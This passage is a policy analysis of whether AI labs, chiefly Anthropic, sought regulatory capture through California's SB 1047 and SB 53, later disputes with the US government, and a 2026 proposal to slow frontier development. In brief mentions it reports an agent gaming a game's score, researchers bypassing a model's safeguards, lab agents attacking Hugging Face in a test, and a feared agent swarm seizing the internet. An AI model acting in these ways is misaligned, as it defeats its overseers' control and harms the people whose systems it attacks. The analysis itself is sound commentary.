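The third reason concerned developers who build on someone else's model, as many start-ups do. Andreessen Horowitz thought that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This was doubtful even in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained that a person became a "developer" only by training or fine-tuning with enough computing power. But the fine-tuning rule did not yet have a minimum cost, and an agency could have lowered the computing threshold. The August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, a figure no agency could change.

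Wiener's side also made mistakes. In July he told the venture firms that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. Anthropic read the same bill as allowing large penalties even without harm, and Calvin later described the limit to harm or imminent threat as a change made in August.

The amendments did less to address the fear, held by critics quoted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, that liability would stop Meta from releasing such models. Start-ups that cannot afford to train a large model often use open-weight ones, so the bill would then have hurt them without applying to them. Meta complained about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and objected to being responsible for how other people used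 its models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which did not share the venture firms' interests, supported the bill's goals but also thought it could harm open-source developers.

Wiener replied that the duty to shut a model down ended once it left the developer's possession. The final text also made a developer responsible for a harm only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" it. The sponsors did not concede on liability itself. Calvin told Government Technology that a company imposing such a severe risk on the public without good justification should be ready to take responsibility for the consequences.

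That is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't show that Meta would have kept releasing models it couldn't monitor or recall. The bill could therefore have deterred the release of the most capable open models, which would have brought closed labs more customers. Whether that would have been a fault in the bill depends on how dangerous those models would have been.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

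OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. On the entry-barrier theory, OpenAI was a likely supporter, since its chief executive had asked for something stricter 15 months earlier. The company argued that frontier models raised national security questions that the federal government should handle, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected mainly to a state doing the regulating.

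The federal bills OpenAI said it supported would have given the government's AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened access to research computing, and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have put a binding duty on the company.

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters expressing concern, according to a report in ThePrint. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as did the start-up incubator Y Combinator and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it.

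Elon Musk was the best-known supporter of SB 1047 in the industry. His new lab, xAI, was spending enough that it could expect the bill to apply to it. Musk had warned about AI for a decade and was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, so his support has more than one possible explanation. Wanting to keep challengers out is not the most obvious one, since xAI was itself trying to catch up with the leading labs.

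The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it wrong to apply strict standards to a large model regardless of how it was used.

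Newsom was therefore objecting to the feature that protected small companies. A law that met his objection by covering smaller models would have created a higher barrier to entry than SB 1047.

The veto gave OpenAI and the trade groups what they wanted, but that alone doesn't make it corrosive capture. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before, and no public document shows that he vetoed this one because of the companies' lobbying rather than his stated objections.

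### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener based SB 53 on it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the $100 million cost test with a revenue test. The full set of duties applies to developers that have a model above the threshold and, counting their affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill later reused both figures.

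Developers with less revenue but a model above the computing threshold have lighter duties. They must publish a shorter report when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers have these two duties too. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require outside audits, ban any releases or create new liability for catastrophes.

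Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It preferred disclosure rules to "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", a less favorable description of SB 1047 than Amodei had given Newsom. SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal: companies write their own plans, the state punishes false statements, and incident reports are normally due within 15 days. The main part of the proposal that SB 53 omits is the liability clause.

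OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had made both commitments, so this would have relieved it of most new state duties. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path to harmonisation with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Google took no prominent position of its own, but Chamber of Progress, a trade group it helps to fund, opposed the bill.

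New York and Illinois followed California with similar transparency laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass transparency laws in all three states because nobody had known enough about the risks to write more detailed rules. He now thought transparency was no longer enough and wanted mandatory testing by outsiders.

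### Which companies the bills covered, and at what cost

According to Wiener, SB 1047 would have covered no model that was publicly available in July 2024. At the growth rate in training compute reported by Epoch AI, developers whose largest models had taken 3 × 10^25 operations would have passed the bill's threshold of 10^26 in about ten months. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI were the most likely to do so, and a well-funded challenger such as Mistral might have joined them later. The bill would also have required big cloud providers to check their customers.

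The same five companies were the clearest candidates for SB 53's full duties in 2025. Amazon and Microsoft easily passed the revenue test, so they would be covered once they trained a large enough model. A start-up could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the full duties until its revenue passed $500 million, so SB 53 is an even weaker barrier to new competitors than SB 1047.

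Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047's duties expensive and Anthropic called them "feasible", but neither gave a dollar figure for the cost of compliance. Anthropic had some relevant experience, having applied its own safety policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable for a company able to train a covered model. If compliance had cost, hypothetically, $5 million a year, it would have been a minor expense next to training, equal to 5 per cent of the computing bill for the cheapest covered model trained from scratch and 0.5 per cent for a model that cost $1 billion.

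Under SB 1047, the developer of the cheapest model the bill covered could have faced a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all its requirements.

### Barrier or corrosion

The leading labs did not behave like companies that wanted a barrier to entry. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google and Meta criticised it, and Anthropic asked for many changes, most of which made it milder. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in a letter that the bill would benefit big technology companies, but also that it had provoked pushback from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". Both statements could be true if the big companies had misjudged their own interests, but that is hard to believe given their legal resources.

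Corrosive capture predicts these positions much better. The labs wanted weaker duties or a federal law that did not yet exist, and several became friendlier as the rules became lighter. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 had already raised this concern. It began with an open letter in which current and former lab employees warned that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

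The labs may also have had honest objections. Fifty different state laws would be a nuisance even to a company that wanted strict regulation, and Anthropic was right that safety testing was immature. But a company that wants one good federal law will often raise the same objections to a state bill as a company that wants no law. The best way to tell them apart is to look at what they ask for in Washington. In 2025, OpenAI asked there for relief from state laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily.

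The corrosive theory explains Anthropic's behavior least well. Anthropic could have opposed SB 53 or kept quiet like Google, but it chose to support a law that applied to itself.

### Whether matching existing practice is an advantage

A more plausible charge against Anthropic is that it supports rules it already follows, in order to impose costs on other large labs. It was the first lab to publish a safety policy of the kind both bills required. In August 2024 it told Newsom that Google and OpenAI had similar policies, but that some companies had none and others had been vague. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and create "a level playing field".

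Suppose one lab spends $20 million a year on safety testing and its rival spends $2 million (these figures are invented). A law that makes every lab spend at least $15 million a year costs the first lab nothing and the rival another $13 million a year. The first lab is better off than it would be without the law, but it still spends $5 million more than its rival. The law reduces a disadvantage the lab took on voluntarily. A public-spirited legislator might want that, so that companies lose less by being careful.

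The gain would be harder to defend if the law required one lab's particular methods, because rivals might then have to spend more than that lab. SB 53 mostly avoids this by letting each company decide what goes in its framework. SB 1047 came closer to it, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether its safety protocol was worse than those of developers with comparable models. This would have favoured whichever lab had the most thorough protocol, as long as that lab kept it up to date.

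Such laws also make Anthropic less distinctive, because it markets itself partly as the careful lab and they require every large lab to publish a safety framework. In the documents for its 2026 share offering, which Lansing quotes, the company warned investors that the rules it advocates could slow its growth "relative to competitors". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning is only weak evidence that Anthropic expected the rules to hurt it.

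Anthropic's 2024 liability proposal would have given it a clearer advantage. The proposal would have made a developer with a poor safety plan partly liable for a catastrophe even if someone else had misused the model. That would have been a greater threat to Meta, which releases open-weight models, than to a closed lab. Anthropic's stated reason was that developers can train a model to refuse destructive requests, which is a serious argument for the rule whoever benefits. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it has no such clause, so putting Meta at a disadvantage was probably not its main reason for wanting a law.

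## David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, October 2025

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the California transparency law that the company had endorsed. Andreessen, Ng and LeCun had made similar charges as private citizens. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was also President Trump's adviser on AI, so he could influence how the government treated Anthropic.

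### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who then ran its policy work. On 13 October 2025 Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He said he was "deeply afraid" and compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

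Clark gave several reasons. He said that Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code used to build their successors. He also recalled that in 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, they trained a program to steer a boat in a racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle one high-score target endlessly, with the boat crashing and catching fire. He thought developers still had the same trouble getting language models to do what they intended.

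Only a small part of the speech was about policy. Clark wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. He did not mention licences or any state bill. The speech best fits Sacks's reading where Clark predicted a crisis and said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". That could describe a plan to exploit fear, but it is also a common observation about politics. The rules Clark asked for were disclosure rules, which do little to keep new competitors out.

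Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Lee (2025) reported in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks's frustration with the company had been building for months.

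Clark responded more to the hostility of Sacks's attack than to the charge of regulatory capture. He called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

### Amodei's statement and Hoffman's defence

Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had always preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the law's revenue exemption, and that harming start-ups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

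Amodei also listed the company's links with the administration, including a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. He said Anthropic had disagreed with only one proposal in Trump's 2025 budget bill, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had voted down 99 to 1.

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. His venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Praise for Anthropic's character, even from a neutral party, would be little evidence of who gained from the state laws.

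### Whether Anthropic caused the state bills

The two best-known bills were Wiener's, not Anthropic's, and Anthropic had tried to soften one of them, SB 1047. States were also passing AI laws for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Colorado had passed one on discrimination by AI systems in 2024, and many states had acted against deepfakes.

Sacks's best evidence is that Anthropic opposed the moratorium, which would have blocked most of these laws. But many other organisations also opposed it, and one company can hardly be the main cause of a 99 to 1 vote. Sacks could also point to the three state transparency laws that Amodei later said Anthropic had helped to pass, but only California's existed in October 2025. Anthropic lobbied actively and effectively for one type of state law, which is much less than being "principally responsible" for these laws as a whole.

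### Whether the laws hurt start-ups

SB 53 had not yet taken effect in October 2025, so it could hardly have been damaging start-ups then, and few start-ups will ever train a model large enough for it to apply. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he said the law applied only to the very largest companies, because smaller companies that train models this large have some lighter duties.

His argument about customers is weaker than it sounds because not all start-ups are Anthropic's customers. Some build apps on its model, Claude, but others train rival models, and Anthropic would gain from a rule that hurt only those rivals. The revenue exemption is a better answer because it protects both groups.

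Sacks may have meant the combined burden of many different state laws, which is a real problem for a small company with one lawyer. Amodei agreed that a single federal law would be better. They disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one.

### Chip exports

Anthropic also disagreed with the administration about selling advanced AI chips to China. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised Trump's plan but still called for "strict export controls". In his October statement, Amodei argued that filling Chinese data centres with American chips was a far greater risk to American leadership than one state law about the largest companies.

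This position probably does serve Anthropic's business. Chinese labs need advanced chips to train models that compete with Claude, and they give many of those models away. If Chinese buyers could not get the chips, more would be left for American labs, perhaps at lower prices. A start-up that builds on a free Chinese model would be worse off if Chinese labs fell behind. Of Anthropic's policies in 2025, this one best fits the claim that the company gains an advantage from the policies it supports, and Sacks did not mention it in his post.

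Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's motive was not purely commercial. It had stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control. No other frontier lab had done this, and Amodei said it cost Anthropic significant short-term revenue. Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who had no AI lab to protect, also opposed the chip sales. A purely commercial company might also have avoided a quarrel over chips with an administration that bought its products. Anthropic's motive remains uncertain, because no public document shows whether it would still support the controls if they hurt its sales.

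### Sacks's investments and ethics waivers

Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, and he stayed in that business while advising Trump as a part-time "special government employee". Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* criticized him for this. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The White House gave Sacks waivers, in which it said he had sold or was selling most of his AI and cryptocurrency assets. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

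Sacks called the report a "nothing burger" and said he had rebutted its accusations in detail before publication. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. A waiver allows an official to act lawfully despite an interest, but it does not remove the interest.

Sacks's investments are a good reason to check his facts, but they don't establish his motive. His claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state bills is poorly supported. His own standard would make him a suspect, because he warned of the ruin of start-ups and favoured a remedy that would have helped companies like those he had invested in. But Carpenter and Moss reject inferring motive from incentive, and the inference is no better when applied to Sacks. He also had less to gain from attacking SB 53 than this suspicion implies, because most start-ups were exempt from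 it. He had more to gain from blocking state laws that did apply to small companies.

### Why a company seeking capture would anger the government

Anthropic's quarrel with the White House looks like evidence against Sacks, because a company that wants favourable rules usually tries to stay friendly with the people who write them. One answer is that Anthropic was courting other policymakers. The Trump administration did not want to regulate AI, so a company that wanted rules had more to hope for from state legislatures, or from whoever took office in 2029.

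The answer is coherent but hard to test, because almost any dispute with a government could be an attempt to win favor with the next one. The plan was also risky because of the threat of federal preemption, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

Anthropic was trying hard to avoid conflict with the White House. Amodei's statement was full of praise for the administration, and on 4 December he met Trump officials and senators to repair relations (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Anthropic still had its Pentagon agreement then, so it had lost some goodwill by supporting SB 53 but not much else. The quarrel is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere in 2025, though the consequences became much more serious in 2026.

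### The Pentagon dispute

Federal agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

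On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use emergency powers to compel it to comply. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to "seize veto power" over military operations.

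This accusation differed from Sacks's. Anthropic was trying to limit what one customer, the Pentagon, did with its product. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Such a contract term places no burden on rivals, and it helped one of them, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

The refusal is better evidence of sincerity than anything Anthropic did in 2025. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a small loss for a company whose annualised revenue had reached $7 billion by October. Losing every customer that also worked for the military could have been ruinous, and Anthropic had three days' notice of that threat. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations. Some customers may well have admired the company for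 refusing, but the threatened losses would have made this a very dangerous way to seek publicity.

The refusal shows that Anthropic would risk a great deal for some of its stated principles. But those principles concerned surveillance and weapons, and a company could be sincere about both while exaggerating the risk of extinction.

A memo that Amodei sent to staff on 27 February is more relevant to Sacks's charge. He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. If he was right, supporting regulation had hurt Anthropic's standing with the Pentagon. But this was Amodei's own explanation, given in an angry memo that went to a large staff and soon leaked. Neither Trump nor Hegseth gave AI regulation as a reason.

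In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation under a different law, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

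The dispute also affects how much weight to give later warnings from AI companies. If the government punishes companies that criticise it, warnings that annoy the government are likely to be rarer, but also more informative because the companies risk punishment by giving them.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Its letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI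 Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

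Eight months after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, the same administration restricted one of the company's models because it thought the model was dangerous. This is awkward for his charge because it shows that alarm about these models was not confined to people who wanted more regulation. It doesn't prove the danger was real, and Anthropic's evidence suggests the government overreacted. NewKerala's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* (2026) reported that Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, wrote on 13 June that he hoped the controls could end quickly once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He disliked heavy regulation even when it applied to a company he had attacked, which is some evidence that he believed what he said about regulation.

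Some commentators blamed Anthropic for the order. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* repeated Sacks's accusation and said no firm had done more to stir up panic about such models, though it also criticised the order. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, was baffled that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep an American model from British users.

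The order applied only to Anthropic and left its rivals' products on sale. A company that had captured its regulator would not expect this treatment. On the day it lost its best product, Anthropic still repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. Supporting that power at such a moment suggests that the company meant it, though it also had a selfish reason to want a law, which would protect it from sudden orders like this one. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argued that Anthropic might gain in the end, since the rest of the industry now wanted a more predictable process too.

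Anthropic's offer to end the dispute gives critics stronger grounds for the accusation than anything in Clark's essay. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. It would also supply tests and tools for the government to apply "across the field", and it was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a standard for judging failed safeguards. Officials who depend on a company's staff, computers and tests may come to see safety as the company sees it. A standard written by four large companies may also suit closed models best, because their developers can filter every request.

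These are risks of capture, but no one has shown that capture resulted. Anthropic invited other developers to help draft the standard, which was voluntary, although the company wanted "strong regulation" to follow. Anthropic made the offers under pressure, just as its main product was coming back on sale, so they are poor evidence of a plan dating from 2025.

### Better relations by September 2026

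By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had more reason to please the administration because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that open hostility from the White House could hinder the sale. Tom Brown, another co-founder, took over much of the contact with officials. At a meeting of G20 ministers on 2 September, he praised a Trump post about the benefits of data centres. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had approved the June order, had just said in an interview that the administration trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked", according to Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*.

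Lutnick described a company giving way to the government, which is nearly the opposite of capture. But companies usually need access to officials before they can influence them, and Anthropic had far more access in September 2026 than when Sacks accused it. On 27 September, Trump had dinner alone with Amodei for the first time (Goddard 2026, *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*), after weeks of dismissing Amodei's calls to slow down AI development.

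## The September 2026 call to slow AI development and the antitrust lawsuit

Amodei made his main call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic and the other three companies, arguing that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement. Critics of the slowdown accused the big labs of trying to stop competing with each other, whereas critics of Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had accused them of trying to keep new rivals out.

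### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that OpenAI's agents attacked during a test of their hacking skills. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

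He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous systems. By 2026 there was plenty to learn from the models, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training.

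The plan had three steps, and only one of them committed anybody to anything when he published it.

| Step | What it involves | Who was committed on 12 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get continuing, employee-like access to a lab, check its safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody |
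| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Nobody |

Under the first step, evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

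The second step may break antitrust law, which can bar competitors from agreeing to limit their products. Amodei wrote that the government need not join the labs' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The second step also includes limits on the rate of progress, and if the talks succeeded, the companies would presumably want legal cover for those limits as well.

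### The other labs' replies

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework for safety but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the proposals, though public support commits a company to very little. *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted no part of an AI cartel and that technology executives were too competitive to form one.

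The idea had been circulating for weeks. In July, staff from several leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because the people Amodei addressed had already shown some interest in the idea, their quick agreement with his essay is less suspicious, but the earlier interest also gave the plaintiffs a longer history to cite.

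### Part 2 and the speed limit

Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

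In September the labs were to coordinate with government support, but the November sequel gave the state a larger role, with Amodei wanting Congress to write the main requirements into law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, so he had a better chance of getting a law than in September. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

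Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A company trying to save as much money as possible by agreeing with its rivals to slow down would have no obvious reason to rule out a pause, although rejecting one is convenient for a company that sells AI.

### How a joint slowdown could make money

A frontier lab spends heavily on new models partly because its rivals do. If two labs both double their spending and improve equally fast, neither gains customers from the other, and much of the money only maintains their existing positions. If they both cut back by the same amount, they keep those positions and save the money, while their customers pay the same subscription for slower progress.

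Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs each have $20 billion in annual revenue and spend $12 billion a year developing models. Slowing down would halve that spending. But if only one of them slowed, it would lose $8 billion in revenue to the other. Leaving out all other costs, their annual profits would be:

| | Lab A's profit | Lab B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | $8 billion | $8 billion |
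| Both slow down | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| Only A slows down | $6 billion | $16 billion |

Both labs would earn more if they both slowed down, but each would earn more still by racing while the other slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. To escape it, the labs need an agreement the law allows, a way to check that both are keeping it, and some penalty for breaking it. They also need to consider labs that have not signed. If a third lab kept racing and took more than $6 billion in revenue from each of the two, the slowdown would leave both worse off than the race.

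Amodei's plan could meet each of these needs. Embedded evaluators would check compliance, a waiver would make the talks legal, and legislation would punish labs that cheated and cover those that had refused to join. The chip export controls he supports would hold back Chinese labs. To somebody looking for a cartel, the most incriminating part of the essay is his statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

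But a sincere safety agreement would need all the same things. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to a less careful one, and an agreement that nobody can check will not last. The plan's design therefore can't show whether its purpose is safety or profit. How the labs use the money they save would be better evidence. If they spent it on safety research, as Amodei said they should, the extra profit in the table would shrink or disappear.

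Unlike an entry barrier, a slowdown cuts established firms' costs and, if it applies only to the most advanced labs, makes it easier for others to catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, Amodei responded to the accusation of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". This is a reasonable reply to people who allege an entry barrier, but it doesn't answer the cartel theory, which holds that frontier companies profit by all slowing down together.

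A private agreement to slow down involves no regulation, so it would be regulatory capture only if the labs got the government to permit or enforce it for their own benefit and against the public interest. The waiver matters to the accusation because it would be a form of government permission.

### Critics on the left and right

Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly power, published his version the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was responding to the general alarm and not to the plan. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argued that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic". He doubted that their companies had a sustainable business. They were competing fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models, and OpenAI had just cut its prices. This gives them a motive for a truce, since firms in a price war have the most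 to gain from ending it. But Stoller also conceded that AI was becoming more capable and that dangerous events had happened recently, which are reasons for alarm that executives didn't create.

Dave Karpf, who often analyses technology executives' manifestos, thought Amodei believed what he wrote, but made a charge of *advantage*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefited Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise any that got in its way. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and wanted the government to require every lab to adopt testing practices Anthropic already had.

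Karpf is right that the leader gains most from an agreement that keeps the labs in their current order. He is less convincing on the speed limit, which would most constrain whichever lab was improving fastest. It is also hard to see why Altman and Musk would help Anthropic stay ahead of them. They might have done so to save money, or because they were worried too, but neither motive is specific to Anthropic.

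His criticism of embedded evaluators is stronger. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, many would eventually apply to work there. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from funders who had invested in Anthropic. He thought the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

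This argument is about *outcome*, and it applies even if everyone involved is honest. A law could deal with part of it by giving evaluators public funding and access that the lab could not withdraw. Amodei's November proposal would require evaluators by law, which addresses Karpf's point about compulsion but not necessarily his point about pay.

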